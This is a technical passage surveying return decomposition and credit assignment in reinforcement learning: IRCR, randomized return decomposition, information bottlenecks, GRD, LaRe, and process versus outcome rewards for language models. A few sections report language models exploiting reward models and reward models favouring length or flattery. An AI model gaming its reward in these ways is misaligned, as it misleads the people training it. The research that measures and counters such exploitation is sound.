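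rescaled return = (return − lowest return so far) / (highest return so far − lowest return so far)

This average replaces the environment's reward in the usual update of the agent's Q-values. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds the new return to the list of every pair in the trajectory and updates the highest and lowest returns, so the rewards change as the agent gathers experience. A pair with an empty list gets a reward of 0, the same as a pair that has only led to the lowest return.

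Lists don't work for robots, because their states almost never repeat. For such problems, Gangwani and colleagues use Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their Q-values. SAC learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps and their rewards. IRCR replaces each stored reward with the return of the trajectory that the step came from, rescaled when the algorithm draws the step for training. The Q-value network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so in effect it averages over similar steps without computing an explicit average. The method needs no extra network and very little extra computation.

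### Results for IRCR

On the 50-by-50 grid described earlier, training ran for 15,000 episodes of 150 steps each. Q-learning, the standard method for learning a table of Q-values, did better with IRCR's rewards than with the final distance score alone.

Gangwani and colleagues then tested IRCR on MuJoCo robots with a single score at the end of each episode, using five random seeds. SAC learned nothing useful from the final score alone, but with IRCR it learned faster than every other method on all the tasks. The comparison included two other methods. One trained a network to tell the agent's best past trajectories from its recent ones and rewarded steps that resembled those in the best. The other was the Transformer regression of Liu and colleagues, which had no results on three tasks.

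The comparison with regression says less about how to divide a score than it seems to. Liu and colleagues trained their policy with PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates, while SAC keeps reusing old data and usually needs far fewer steps. A fairer test keeps the training algorithm fixed. Gangwani and colleagues did this with TD3, an algorithm similar to SAC. They also tried giving SAC 10-step returns, a standard way of passing rewards back over several steps at once:

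| Task | SAC with 10-step returns | TD3 with the final score only | TD3 with IRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 626 | 235 | 2,981 |
| Half-Cheetah | −42 | −123 | 6,844 |

These gains are too large for the choice of algorithm to explain. The gain was smaller on a robot arm that had to insert a peg into a hole, where SAC scored 160 with IRCR and 104 without it. Random actions scored 90.

The last test was a cooperative task in which teams of three to eight rovers searched a flat area for points of interest. A team harvested a point only when enough rovers were close to it at the same time, and the required number ranged from one to four. TD3 with IRCR harvested more points and learned faster than TD3 with the environment's own rewards, which were zero for any rover not near a point. Spreading the team's score over all its steps gave the rovers a reward to learn from even when they were far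 from any point.

### How past behaviour distorts the averages

The average for a step depends on what the agent did afterwards, so bad decisions later in an episode lower the reward for a good early decision. The table shows how serious this can be in the running example. It compares a record in which each trajectory is equally common with one in which the agent chose x 90% of the time after L but only 10% of the time after R.

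| Trajectory | True score | IRCR total, even record | IRCR total, skewed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2.8 + 3 = 5.8 |
| L, then y | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2.8 + 1 = 3.8 |
| R, then x | 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0.4 + 4 = 4.4 |
| R, then y | 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |

With the even record, IRCR ranks all four trajectories correctly. With the skewed record, L averages a score of 2.8 because x usually followed it, and R averages 0.4 because y usually did. An agent trained on these rewards would choose L then x, although R then x scores higher. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty would still reproduce all four scores, since every trajectory appears in the record.

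More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the averages would settle at the same wrong values, but new behaviour can change them. Suppose the record starts with 50 episodes on each branch, and the agent now mostly follows L and x but tries R in one episode out of 20. At C it picks x, which has a reward of 4, against 0 for y. Each episode through R therefore adds a score of 4 to R's list, while L's average rises towards 3. R followed by x takes the lead once R's average passes about 2, which happens after roughly 40 visits to R, or 800 episodes in total.

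Without those visits, the mistake is permanent. R's average stays at 0.4, while each new episode of L and x raises L's average and strengthens the agent's preference. Someone who has only a fixed archive of old trajectories can't correct the mistake either. Gangwani and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest combining IRCR with methods that encourage exploration, though they saw no sign of the problem in their own experiments.

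Their replay buffer also provides some protection. It keeps the 300,000 most recent steps and, separately, the ten episodes with the highest returns. In the example, the old episodes of R and y would eventually drop out, but the five old episodes of R and x would stay among the ten best. R's average would then be 4. The version with tables lacks this protection because it never discards a return.

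A record skewed towards high scores can also help. Gangwani and colleagues describe a task with two decisions in which one trajectory scores 3 and the other three score 1. If all four appear equally often in the record, the best trajectory has an IRCR total of 4 and the next highest total is 3. If the best trajectory makes up about 70% of the record, those totals become 5.5 and 3.75. No set of step rewards adds up to these four scores, because the good result requires a particular combination of actions. IRCR still ranks the best trajectory first, so it can be useful for training even when the sum assumption fails.

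Gangwani and colleagues justify IRCR by analogy with the cross-entropy method, which also improves by favouring whatever scored best, but they don't prove that IRCR converges to a good policy. IRCR's rewards tend to be higher for steps from better trajectories, so maximising them should produce a policy that beats the average of past policies. The skewed example is consistent with this argument but shows how little it guarantees. If the agent chose L and R equally often, its average score was 1.6. IRCR leads it to a policy that scores 3, but it may never reach the policy that scores 4.

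### Fitting random subsets of the steps

Regression avoids this bias but has to process a whole trajectory to calculate a single error. Ren and colleagues designed RRD to make that cheaper. For each update, they pick K of the trajectory's T steps at random, add up the model's rewards for those steps, and multiply by T/K to estimate the total for the whole trajectory. The loss is the squared difference from the recorded score:

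(score − (T/K) × sum of the K chosen step rewards)²

With 1,000 steps and K = 64, the network processes 64 steps instead of 1,000, and the sum is multiplied by about 15.6.

The estimated total is right on average but varies with the choice of steps, and squaring turns that variation into an extra cost. Ren and colleagues prove that the expected loss is exactly

regression loss + average over trajectories of (T² × V × w)

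where V is the variance of the model's step rewards within a trajectory, and the weight w is

w = (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

The proof writes the error as the difference between the score and the model's full total, plus the difference between that total and its estimate from the subset. When this sum is squared, the cross term averages to zero because the estimate is right on average. The first difference squared is the regression loss, and the second difference squared averages to the variance of the estimate. The formula for w is the standard one for sampling without replacement.

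When K equals T, the weight is 0 and RRD becomes ordinary regression. When K is 1, the weight is 1 and the model has to predict the whole score from each step separately. If all trajectories have the same length and the model is flexible enough, its best prediction for each pair is 1/T of that pair's average score, which is IRCR's reward divided by T. If the lengths differ, the result is a weighted average in which longer trajectories count for more.

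In the running example with an even record, the two extremes give these totals:

| Trajectory | True score | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| L, then y | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| R, then x | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R, then y | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With K = 1, the order is right but the differences are too small. The true step rewards fit every score perfectly, but their loss is 4.5 because of the penalty on unequal steps. The rewards that produce the K = 1 column have a loss of 1.25. So when the true rewards differ from step to step, the penalty can give wrong rewards a lower loss than the true ones.

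A two-step episode has no K between these extremes, but drawing a single step with probability w and both steps otherwise gives the penalty a weight of w. The fitted total for each trajectory is then

(score + w × average score of trajectories with the same first step) / (1 + w)

With the skewed record, R and x correctly score higher in total than L and x whenever w is below about 0.42. A small smoothing penalty therefore makes the totals reliable, but the step rewards still depend on past behaviour. For any w above zero, L gets 1.4 and R gets 0.2, half their average scores, whereas both would get 1 with an even record.

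### Results for RRD

Ren and colleagues tested RRD with K = 64 on MuJoCo tasks that lasted up to 1,000 steps and gave one score per episode. They repeated each experiment 30 times. RRD generally learned faster and reached better final policies than IRCR, RUDDER and two other methods. IRCR's published SAC settings differed from the standard ones used for RRD, so they ran IRCR with both. The standard settings helped IRCR on some tasks, but it still performed worse than RRD overall.

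The RRD paper also compared the learned rewards with the robots' movements at 1,000 steps sampled during training. Steps that carried the robot further forward received higher rewards, which suggests that RRD had found at least the main source of the score.

The most informative experiment removed the penalty by estimating the variance term from each subset and subtracting it, which leaves an unbiased estimate of the regression loss. If the penalty were only a drawback accepted to reduce computation, removing it should have improved the results, but the unbiased version did worse on most tasks. Ren and colleagues suggest two reasons. The penalty selects smooth rewards from the many sets that fit the scores, and these may be better for training. It may also make the updates less noisy. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't compare RRD with regression on whole trajectories,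 since the unbiased version still learns from small random subsets.

In tests with K between 1 and 128, a heavy penalty hurt performance. Larger values of K generally did better, although going beyond 64 made little difference except on HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early and so are the longest on average.

The Atari tests covered four games, with five runs per game, and included Pong, where an episode can last more than 20,000 steps. RRD with K = 32 beat all the other methods in three of the games, and IRCR won in the fourth, RoadRunner. Ren and colleagues suspect that IRCR won there because it doesn't have to train a reward network on images.

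### Later comparisons

IRCR has fared worse in later work. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) gave robots a score every 20 steps and ran each method seven times on five tasks. IRCR did well on Hopper but badly on Ant, Walker2d and Reacher. The researchers suspect that the averaging produced misleading rewards, and conclude that the method isn't safe for tasks with delayed rewards. Two of IRCR's three inventors, Zhou and Peng, co-wrote the paper.

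Their own alternative splits the predicted Q-value into one part for the current step and another for the earlier steps since the last score. Only the first part affects the policy updates, which makes them less noisy. The method performed nearly as well as SAC trained with a reward at every step.

The evidence on IRCR is mixed. Gangwani and colleagues had found it the fastest learner on Ant, with a much longer delay. Han and colleagues wrote their own version for repeated scores, so some of the difference may come from the implementation. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, again found that IRCR performed poorly on four MuJoCo tasks, including HalfCheetah with TD3, almost the same combination that gave Gangwani and colleagues their largest gain. However, IRCR slightly outperformed Diaster on Humanoid-Standup in the comparison by Lin and colleagues described earlier. IRCR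 is worth running as a baseline because it takes so little work to run, but a good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

Qu and colleagues describe how it could go wrong. An agent has to find a hidden button that opens a door, but a light switch is easier to reach. Early in training, many of the successful trajectories include switching on the light because the agent often does that. A method that uses only scores may then reward switching on the light, and the agent can get stuck on a poor solution. They also measured how far the learned step rewards were from the true ones. On Reacher, the average error was 0.011 for the unbiased version of RRD and 0.004 for regression on whole trajectories. On HalfCheetah, the errors were 10.7 and 9.6, but they varied too much between runs to favour either method. These results give no sign that random subsets recover the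 true rewards more accurately, whatever their effect on training speed.

A test on human conversations gives a similar warning. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, used 1,656 video conversations, which lasted 31 minutes on average. After each one, the participants rated how positive they had felt. The task was to divide that rating among the individual utterances. The table gives the mean squared difference between the actual ratings and the sums of the predicted rewards:

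| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| RRD, K = 32 | 172 |
| RRD, K = 160 | 188 |
| Always predicting the average rating | 245 |
| RUDDER | 286 |
| IRCR | 394 |

IRCR's rewards aren't meant to add up to the score, so its poor result counts against it less than it might seem. RRD's good result overstates how useful its rewards are for training. When Lee and colleagues used them to train the language model Llama 2, people said they would use the trained model again in 11% of cases, compared with 28% for the original. RRD had fitted the overall ratings fairly well but gave nearly the same reward to every utterance, so the model had little to learn from.

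The variance penalty would produce rewards like these, but so would a network that had learned little from a small number of ratings. When Lee and colleagues also trained the rewards on the listener's facial expressions, the variance of the rewards more than tripled, the error on the ratings barely changed, and the share of people who would use the chatbot again rose to 42%. They trained each model only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

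### Choosing K

For episodes of about 1,000 steps, a K of 64 is a sensible starting point. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) used the same value for its RRD baseline. But no single value suits every task. Qu and colleagues used 10 for tasks with several simulated particles and had to adjust K for each StarCraft map.

If each update can process only a fixed number of steps, a larger K also means fewer trajectories per update. Ren and colleagues used 256 steps per update in all their MuJoCo tests, which gives the following trade-off for episodes of 1,000 steps:

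| K | Weight of the penalty | Trajectories per update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.124 | 32 |
| 32 | 0.030 | 8 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 4 |
| 128 | 0.007 | 2 |

K doesn't have to grow in proportion to the length of the episode. As in an opinion poll, the accuracy of the estimate depends mainly on the sample size, and the weight is close to 1/K whenever K is much smaller than T. A small sample works well when many steps contribute to the score, as in running.

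Estimating the total from a random subset of steps works badly when a single step earns the whole score. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 steps and one of them earns the full score of 1. A subset of 64 steps includes that step only 6.4% of the time, and when it does, assigning the step its true reward of 1 gives an estimated total of 15.6. If the other steps have a reward of zero, the loss is smallest when the decisive step gets a reward of 0.064, which is K/T. An agent could still learn from this, because the right step still has the highest reward. But the sizes of the rewards would be badly wrong, so using whole trajectories is better for explaining the score, when that is feasible.

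The same applies to short episodes, where subsets save little computation, and to fixed records that may be skewed like the one above. If using whole trajectories makes the rewards erratic, lowering K is a simple way to smooth them.

The training loss doesn't show which K is best, because a smaller K increases the penalty and so gives a loss at least as high for the same step rewards. A fair comparison adds up the rewards over each complete held-out trajectory and measures the error against its score. It should also report the variance of the rewards within each trajectory, since a model that gives every step the same reward can still have a low error, as it did with the conversations.

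## Narrowing what the reward model can see

The methods covered so far give the reward model the whole state and action, including details unrelated to the score. With only one score per trajectory, the model can easily credit the wrong details. Researchers have tried limiting how much information the reward can depend on, selecting the state variables that affect it, and replacing the state with a few measures written by a language model. Each approach can improve training, but none adds evidence about which step rewards are true.

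### How an irrelevant detail takes credit

Suppose states B and C in the running example also record whether a lamp is on. By coincidence, the lamp was on in both trajectories that ended with x and off in both that ended with y. The regression gets a seventh column for the lamp.

Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty still matches all four scores, but it now gives the lamp a reward of 1.86, more than any action receives. An agent that could switch on the lamp would therefore learn to do so. At B, the reward for x drops to 0.43 and the reward for y becomes 0.29. Without the lamp, regression correctly found that x beats y by 2 at B, but now the gap is only 0.14.

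One extra recording could reveal the mistake. If L followed by x still scored 3 with the lamp off, an exact fit would have to give the lamp a reward of zero. But the risk of such a mistake grows with the number of irrelevant details. A lamp that is on or off at random has a 1 in 16 chance of matching x in all four trajectories. With 20 such lamps, the chance that at least one matches is 72%.

The state in the robot task HumanoidStandup has 376 numbers, while a record of 100 trajectories has only 100 scores. A reward that is a weighted sum of those 376 numbers can almost always match every score, even if the scores are shuffled among the trajectories.

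Some false associations, like the light switch in the earlier hidden door button example, come from the agent's habits rather than chance. More episodes from the same agent would repeat that pattern.

### Limiting information with a noisy code

The variational information bottleneck (VIB) penalizes the reward model for using details of its input. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) traces it to Alemi and colleagues (2016), who used it to reduce overfitting in classifiers.

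For return decomposition, it works in three stages:

1. An encoder network reads a state-action pair x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in a short code.
2. The model draws the code z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A decoder network turns the code into a step reward f(z).

The loss for a trajectory is

(score − sum of the decoded rewards)² + β × average of KL[E(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

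Here E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for input x, and r(z) is a fixed reference distribution, usually a standard normal. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, averaged under the first distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

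This penalty limits the mutual information between inputs and codes, which is the amount that a code reveals about its input. If p(z) is the overall distribution of codes across all inputs, the mutual information is

I(X, Z) = average of KL[E(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

Calculating p(z) is difficult because it mixes the code distributions for every possible input. The method therefore uses r(z) in its place. To see the effect, split the logarithm:

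log(E/r) = log(E/p) + log(p/r)

Averaging both sides over inputs and codes gives

average of KL[E(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X, Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]

The last term can't be negative, so the penalty is always at least as large as the mutual information. Keeping the penalty small therefore keeps the mutual information small.

For a code of one number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A code that ignores its input has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is 0. If there are two inputs, with means of 1 and −1 and a σ of 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The true information can't exceed 1 bit, because there are only two inputs.

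The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes information in the code. When β is zero, the encoder can shrink the noise until the code carries every detail, and the method becomes ordinary regression. When β is very large, every input gets the same code distribution and every step gets the same expected reward. At intermediate values, the code retains a detail only if it reduces the error in the scores by enough to offset the added penalty.

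Long episodes are also difficult because the model draws a separate code for every step, so the noise accumulates in the total reward. If the noise in each decoded reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the total over 1,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Minimising the squared error then leads to rewards that barely respond to the code, whatever the value of β.

Qu and colleagues compared the bottleneck with LaRe, their method based on a language model. They added the bottleneck to regression on whole trajectories in tasks with simulated particles, and to the unbiased version of randomized return decomposition (RRD) in MuJoCo. LaRe did clearly better in both settings. This is evidence that compression alone doesn't replace knowledge of the task. But LaRe also received a written description of the goal and the meaning of each state variable, while the bottleneck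 had only the scores, so this isn't a clean comparison of ways to compress.

### Bottlenecks in other reward models

Bottlenecks have worked better in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, where a network called the discriminator learns to tell apart an expert's behaviour and the learner's, and its output supplies the reward. A discriminator that is always right gives the learner little indication of how to improve, so Peng and colleagues limited the information in its internal representation to keep it from becoming too accurate.

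They set a limit on the average penalty and adjusted β during training, raising it when the penalty exceeded the limit and lowering it otherwise. In a test where a simulated character learned to run from video, adjusting β worked better than every fixed value they tried. Small fixed values had almost no effect, while large ones sped up early learning but led to worse final performance.

Peng and colleagues' reward-transfer experiment is closer to the present problem. They used each method to infer a reward from the behaviour of an expert that had learned to reach a goal in a maze, then used that reward to train a new agent in a mirror image of the maze. The table gives the average true return over five runs, with standard deviations. The gradient penalty is a different technique, which discourages sharp changes in the discriminator's output.

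| Method | Mirrored C-maze | Mirrored S-maze |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | −15.3 ± 7.8 | −0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty only | −9.1 ± 0.4 | −0.1 ± 0.3 |
| Random code, β = 0 | −25.5 ± 7.2 | 62.3 ± 33.2 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 ± 2.2 | 74.0 ± 38.7 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.2 ± 0.4 | 156.5 ± 5.6 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the harder S-maze, the combination matched the expert, while the methods without a random code failed. In the C-maze, the gradient penalty alone was enough. Peng and colleagues conclude that the information limit matters because performance fell in both mazes when they set β to zero. This evidence is convincing for the C-maze, but in the S-maze the difference between 62 and 74 is small compared with the variation between runs.

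*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Its reward model, InfoRM, is trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. InfoRM has the same encoder, random code and decoder, but its loss measures the error in predicting which answer people preferred instead of the error in the scores.

Four language models were trained with InfoRM's reward, and GPT-4 compared the results. With Llama 2 on a set of helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's answers won 58.5% of comparisons against those from a standard reward model and lost 13.9%. The advantage was less consistent when the standard method also penalised the language model for moving away from its starting point. Against that version on harmlessness prompts, InfoRM won 34.9% of comparisons and lost 28.4% with Llama 2, but won 29.7% and lost 37.8% with Qwen2.5.

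The codes were also useful for monitoring, because answers that GPT-4 had flagged as exploiting the reward model had codes far from those of ordinary answers. Miao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for that distance during training. These results support using a bottleneck to make a reward model harder to exploit, but they don't show that a bottleneck can divide a score among steps, because each human judgement applied to a whole answer.

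### Selecting the variables that affect the reward

A bottleneck makes all information costly but doesn't identify which parts of the state matter. Generative return decomposition (GRD), which Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, makes that choice explicit. It gives each state variable and each component of the action a switch. The reward network receives only the inputs whose switches are on:

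step reward = g(selected state variables, selected action components) + noise

A second set of switches records which variables affect each variable in the next state. For example, a robot's joint speed may not affect the reward directly but still change its position, which does.

GRD learns a probability for every switch. During training it samples the switches at random, and afterwards it keeps those that are more likely to be on than off. The loss combines the squared error in the total score, the error in predicting the next state, and a penalty for switches that are likely to be on. The agent also sees only the variables that affect the reward, directly or through other variables.

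Zhang and colleagues compared GRD with both versions of RRD and with the even-splitting method IRCR on eight MuJoCo tasks, using five random seeds. GRD had the best results on all eight. Its return was about 15,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with 12,500 for the next-best method, and about 6,500 on Ant, compared with 6,000.

Part of this gain comes from simplifying the agent's own input. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agent the full state but kept GRD's rewards, performance fell on every task. They also tested GRD on Ant, where 84 of the 111 state variables are unused. Random noise in the unused variables lowered the other methods' scores but not GRD's. They added the noise after training, so the test shows that the agent ignored those variables, but it measures the accuracy of the rewards only indirectly.

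The learned switches are better evidence about the rewards. On Ant, GRD's switches marked all eight action components as affecting the reward, which is correct because the simulator penalizes the force used at every joint. In plots, the learned rewards also followed the true ones closely.

Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that the data identify the true reward function, assuming there are no hidden common causes. In their proof, they write the reward as a weighted sum of features and find the weights with ridge regression, which has exactly one solution. But that solution needn't be the true reward function. In the running example, ridge regression also has exactly one solution, and every step reward it gives is wrong.

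Correct switches wouldn't help there, because both the state and the action affect the reward. GRD should keep both, which leaves the same six unknowns.

### Measures written by a language model

LaRe selects the reward model's inputs using knowledge from outside the recorded trajectories. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the task and the meaning of each state variable, and asked it to write a Python function that calculates a few measures of performance, which they call the latent reward. A neural network then learns to turn these measures into step rewards by regression on the trajectory scores.

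The language model writes five versions of the function and then combines them into one. LaRe runs the result on random states and returns any error messages to the language model until the code works. Without this step, the code ran in none of the attempts on one particle task and in 40% of those on HalfCheetah.

For HumanoidStandup, where a robot must get up from the floor, one function reduced the 376 state variables and 17 action components to six measures: the torso's height, orientation and speed, the joints' angles and speeds, and the force applied.

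Code that runs can still measure the wrong thing. The orientation measure in this function adds up the absolute values of four numbers that describe the torso's rotation and subtracts the total from 1, so an upright torso and one turned exactly upside down get the same value. The automatic check can't detect this because it tests only whether the code runs. The network can partly compensate by relying on height.

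Qu and colleagues measured how strongly the raw state variables and LaRe's measures correlate with the true step rewards:

| Task | State variables | Average correlation | LaRe's measures (average number) | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
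| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 |

The averages show that LaRe removes many irrelevant variables, but not that its measures contain more information about the reward. The function calculates those measures from the state and action, so they can't add information. A state with one perfect predictor and many irrelevant variables would still have a low average.

The errors in the step rewards are more persuasive evidence. LaRe's average error was 0.7 on HalfCheetah and 0.0002 on Reacher, both less than a tenth of the error given earlier for regression on whole trajectories.

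Some of LaRe's advantage came from the task description. For HumanoidStandup, the description included an instruction to avoid excessive force, which the true reward also penalises. GPT-4o might also have seen the standard tasks in its training data. To test this, Qu and colleagues invented a task in which three agents spread out to form the largest triangle they can while avoiding obstacles. LaRe again beat the other methods, so familiarity with the standard tasks can't explain all of its advantage, although the new task's description also stated the goal.

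Other tests show that both parts of the method matter. LaRe did better than a version in which the language model wrote the whole reward function, so fitting the scores corrected some of the language model's mistakes. Replacing the network with a sum of the measures, each with a plus or minus sign, also worked less well than LaRe, though better than training on the final score alone.

In some tasks, agents trained with LaRe did better than agents trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues suggest that LaRe's measures capture useful qualities, such as stability, that the true reward leaves out. If so, the LaRe agents did better because their rewards differed from the true ones.

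Qu and colleagues also prove tighter error bounds for LaRe than for regression on raw states. The bound on step-reward error grows with the square root of the number of distinct inputs, so merging many state-action pairs into a few sets of measures reduces it. The bound on regret, the reward lost while learning, shrinks too. Both results assume that the measures determine the true reward exactly. They also depend on counting distinct values, so they suit problems small enough to list in a table better than robotics problems, where the measures can vary continuously.

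### What compression can't settle

A bottleneck selects one reward from the many that fit the data, and the simplest of these may be false. In the running example, a code must distinguish steps that have different rewards. With the true rewards, this takes 1.75 bits for a step picked at random from the record. Placing the whole score on the last step takes only 1.55 bits, because L, R and y at C all get zero reward. An ideal bottleneck that fits the scores exactly would therefore select this proxy, which hides the difference between L and R.

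Compression also doesn't settle whether the score came from x or the lamp. The two always occur together in the record, so a code that stores only the lamp carries as much information about the second step as one that stores only the action. GRD would have the same difficulty, because it could fit the scores with either the state and the action or the state and the lamp. Its choice would depend on whether it penalized state variables or actions more heavily.

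Extra assumptions can settle such cases. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how hidden factors produce the text, a model can recover the factors behind people's real preferences and separate them from spurious ones. LaRe likewise relies on the language model's prediction that a lamp is unlikely to matter.

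New evidence is more reliable where it is available. In the running example, two episodes that stopped after the first step would reveal the rewards for L and R, and the four original scores would then determine the rest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar principle to unscored behaviour by choosing environments where new demonstrations would be most informative, but a bias remains in any aspect of the reward that none of the environments tests.

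### Signs of too much compression

Removing a relevant detail causes an error that more data can't fix. Suppose a language model wrote measures for the running example that recorded the action but not the state. The reward model would then have to give x the same reward at B and at C. Its best fit would predict 3.5 for both trajectories that end with x, although R then x scores higher than L then x, and 0.5 for both that end with y. Every prediction would be wrong by 0.5. LaRe's bounds don't cover this case, because the measures no longer determine the reward.

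In a VIB, an average penalty close to zero means that the codes carry almost nothing. The rewards then hardly vary from step to step. In GRD, the warning sign is a very small share of state variables left on together with poor performance. Zhang and colleagues varied the penalty on those switches in the Swimmer task, with these results after a million steps:

| Penalty weight | Share of state variables kept | Return |
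|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 159 ± 25 |
| 0.000003 | 0.50 | 220 ± 102 |
| 0.000005 | 0.66 | 262 ± 94 |
| 0.00005 | 0.17 | 158 ± 90 |

The heaviest penalty did no better than no penalty. The large standard deviations make it hard to say which of the two middle values is better.

Measuring bias alone won't show that a reward model has discarded too much information, because the measure keeps improving as the model discards more. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes this pattern in language models, where reward models often favour long answers. Too heavy a penalty removed the link between reward and length but sharply reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two earlier corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred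 the longer answer. Suppressing one bias can also push training towards others, such as flattery or a confident tone.

One way to choose the strength of a bottleneck is to start with no penalty and raise it gradually, checking the error in the predicted total score on held-out trajectories. If the error falls, the model was probably relying on coincidences. If it rises, the penalty is removing information the model needs. This check won't detect an association that comes from the agent's habits, because the held-out trajectories contain the same habits.

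For those, it is better to change only the suspect detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) does this with mathematics answers, making them longer without changing whether they are correct. In the running example, the equivalent test is to switch the lamp in a recorded state and see whether the predicted reward changes. Someone still has to know that the lamp shouldn't matter, or run the episode again to find out whether it does.

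## Scoring the steps of language models from final outcomes

A language model may write thousands of words of reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers a mathematics problem. When it acts as an agent, it may exchange many messages or run many commands. In both cases, the easiest feedback to collect is a check of the final result, for example against an answer key. The record then has many steps and one score, as in the earlier sections.

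The state is the whole text so far, so states almost never repeat, as with the robots. When the model reasons alone, each new state is the old text plus the new words, and the only randomness is in the model's choice of words.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the most popular training method for reasoning, uses the even split described earlier. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and GRPO sets the credit for each whole answer by comparing its score with the average for the group.

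### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on every step. An outcome reward model learns to predict feedback on the final result and is the counterpart of the process reward models introduced earlier.

The best-known comparison is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), for which OpenAI paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. The labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. A process reward model built on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. Its score for a solution was the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step.

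The test was to pick the best of many finished solutions to the same problem. The process reward model picked correctly on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote among the answers.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. The large process reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Process supervision still performed better than outcome supervision. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than those from checking the final answer, because solutions that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning pass that check.

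This experiment showed that step labels help to select solutions, but Lightman and colleagues didn't use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Later evidence on process reward models is more mixed. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports that, on the ProcessBench benchmark, trained process reward models did worse than general language models prompted to judge the steps when the problems differed from the training data. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared rewards for training a very small model, with half a billion parameters. Process rewards alone often led to long chains of reasoning that contradicted themselves, and outcome rewards alone led to errors in arithmetic and derivation. A mixture produced fewer catastrophic errors than either.

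### Estimating a step's score by continuing the text

Hiring people to label each step is expensive, so many researchers infer the labels from final answers. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a language model write several continuations, and count how many reach the right answer. If six out of eight do, the step gets a score of 0.75.

This score is a noisy estimate of the probability of success from that point. With eight continuations and a true probability of 0.5, its standard deviation is about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a model trained to match such scores exactly may learn the noise.

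Even a perfect estimate of whether a partial solution will succeed wouldn't show whether its latest step was correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that predict whether a partial solution will succeed. The two measures differ whenever a language model recovers from a mistake or goes wrong after a correct step.

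### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

The only reward is 1 for a right answer, so the probability of success after a step is the step's Q-value. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that using this Q-value as the step's reward can lead to the wrong policy, and that using the advantage instead avoids this problem. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which is the return the agent can expect before it chooses an action there.

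Both quantities depend on a reference policy, which determines what happens after the step. In the running example, suppose the reference policy goes L, and would pick x at B but y at C:

| Step | Q-value | Value of the state | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| R at A | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| x at B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| y at B | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| x at C | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| y at C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A new agent that maximises the sum of these step rewards would face the following totals:

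| Trajectory | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then x | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| L, then y | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| R, then x | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| R, then y | 0 | 0 | −3 |

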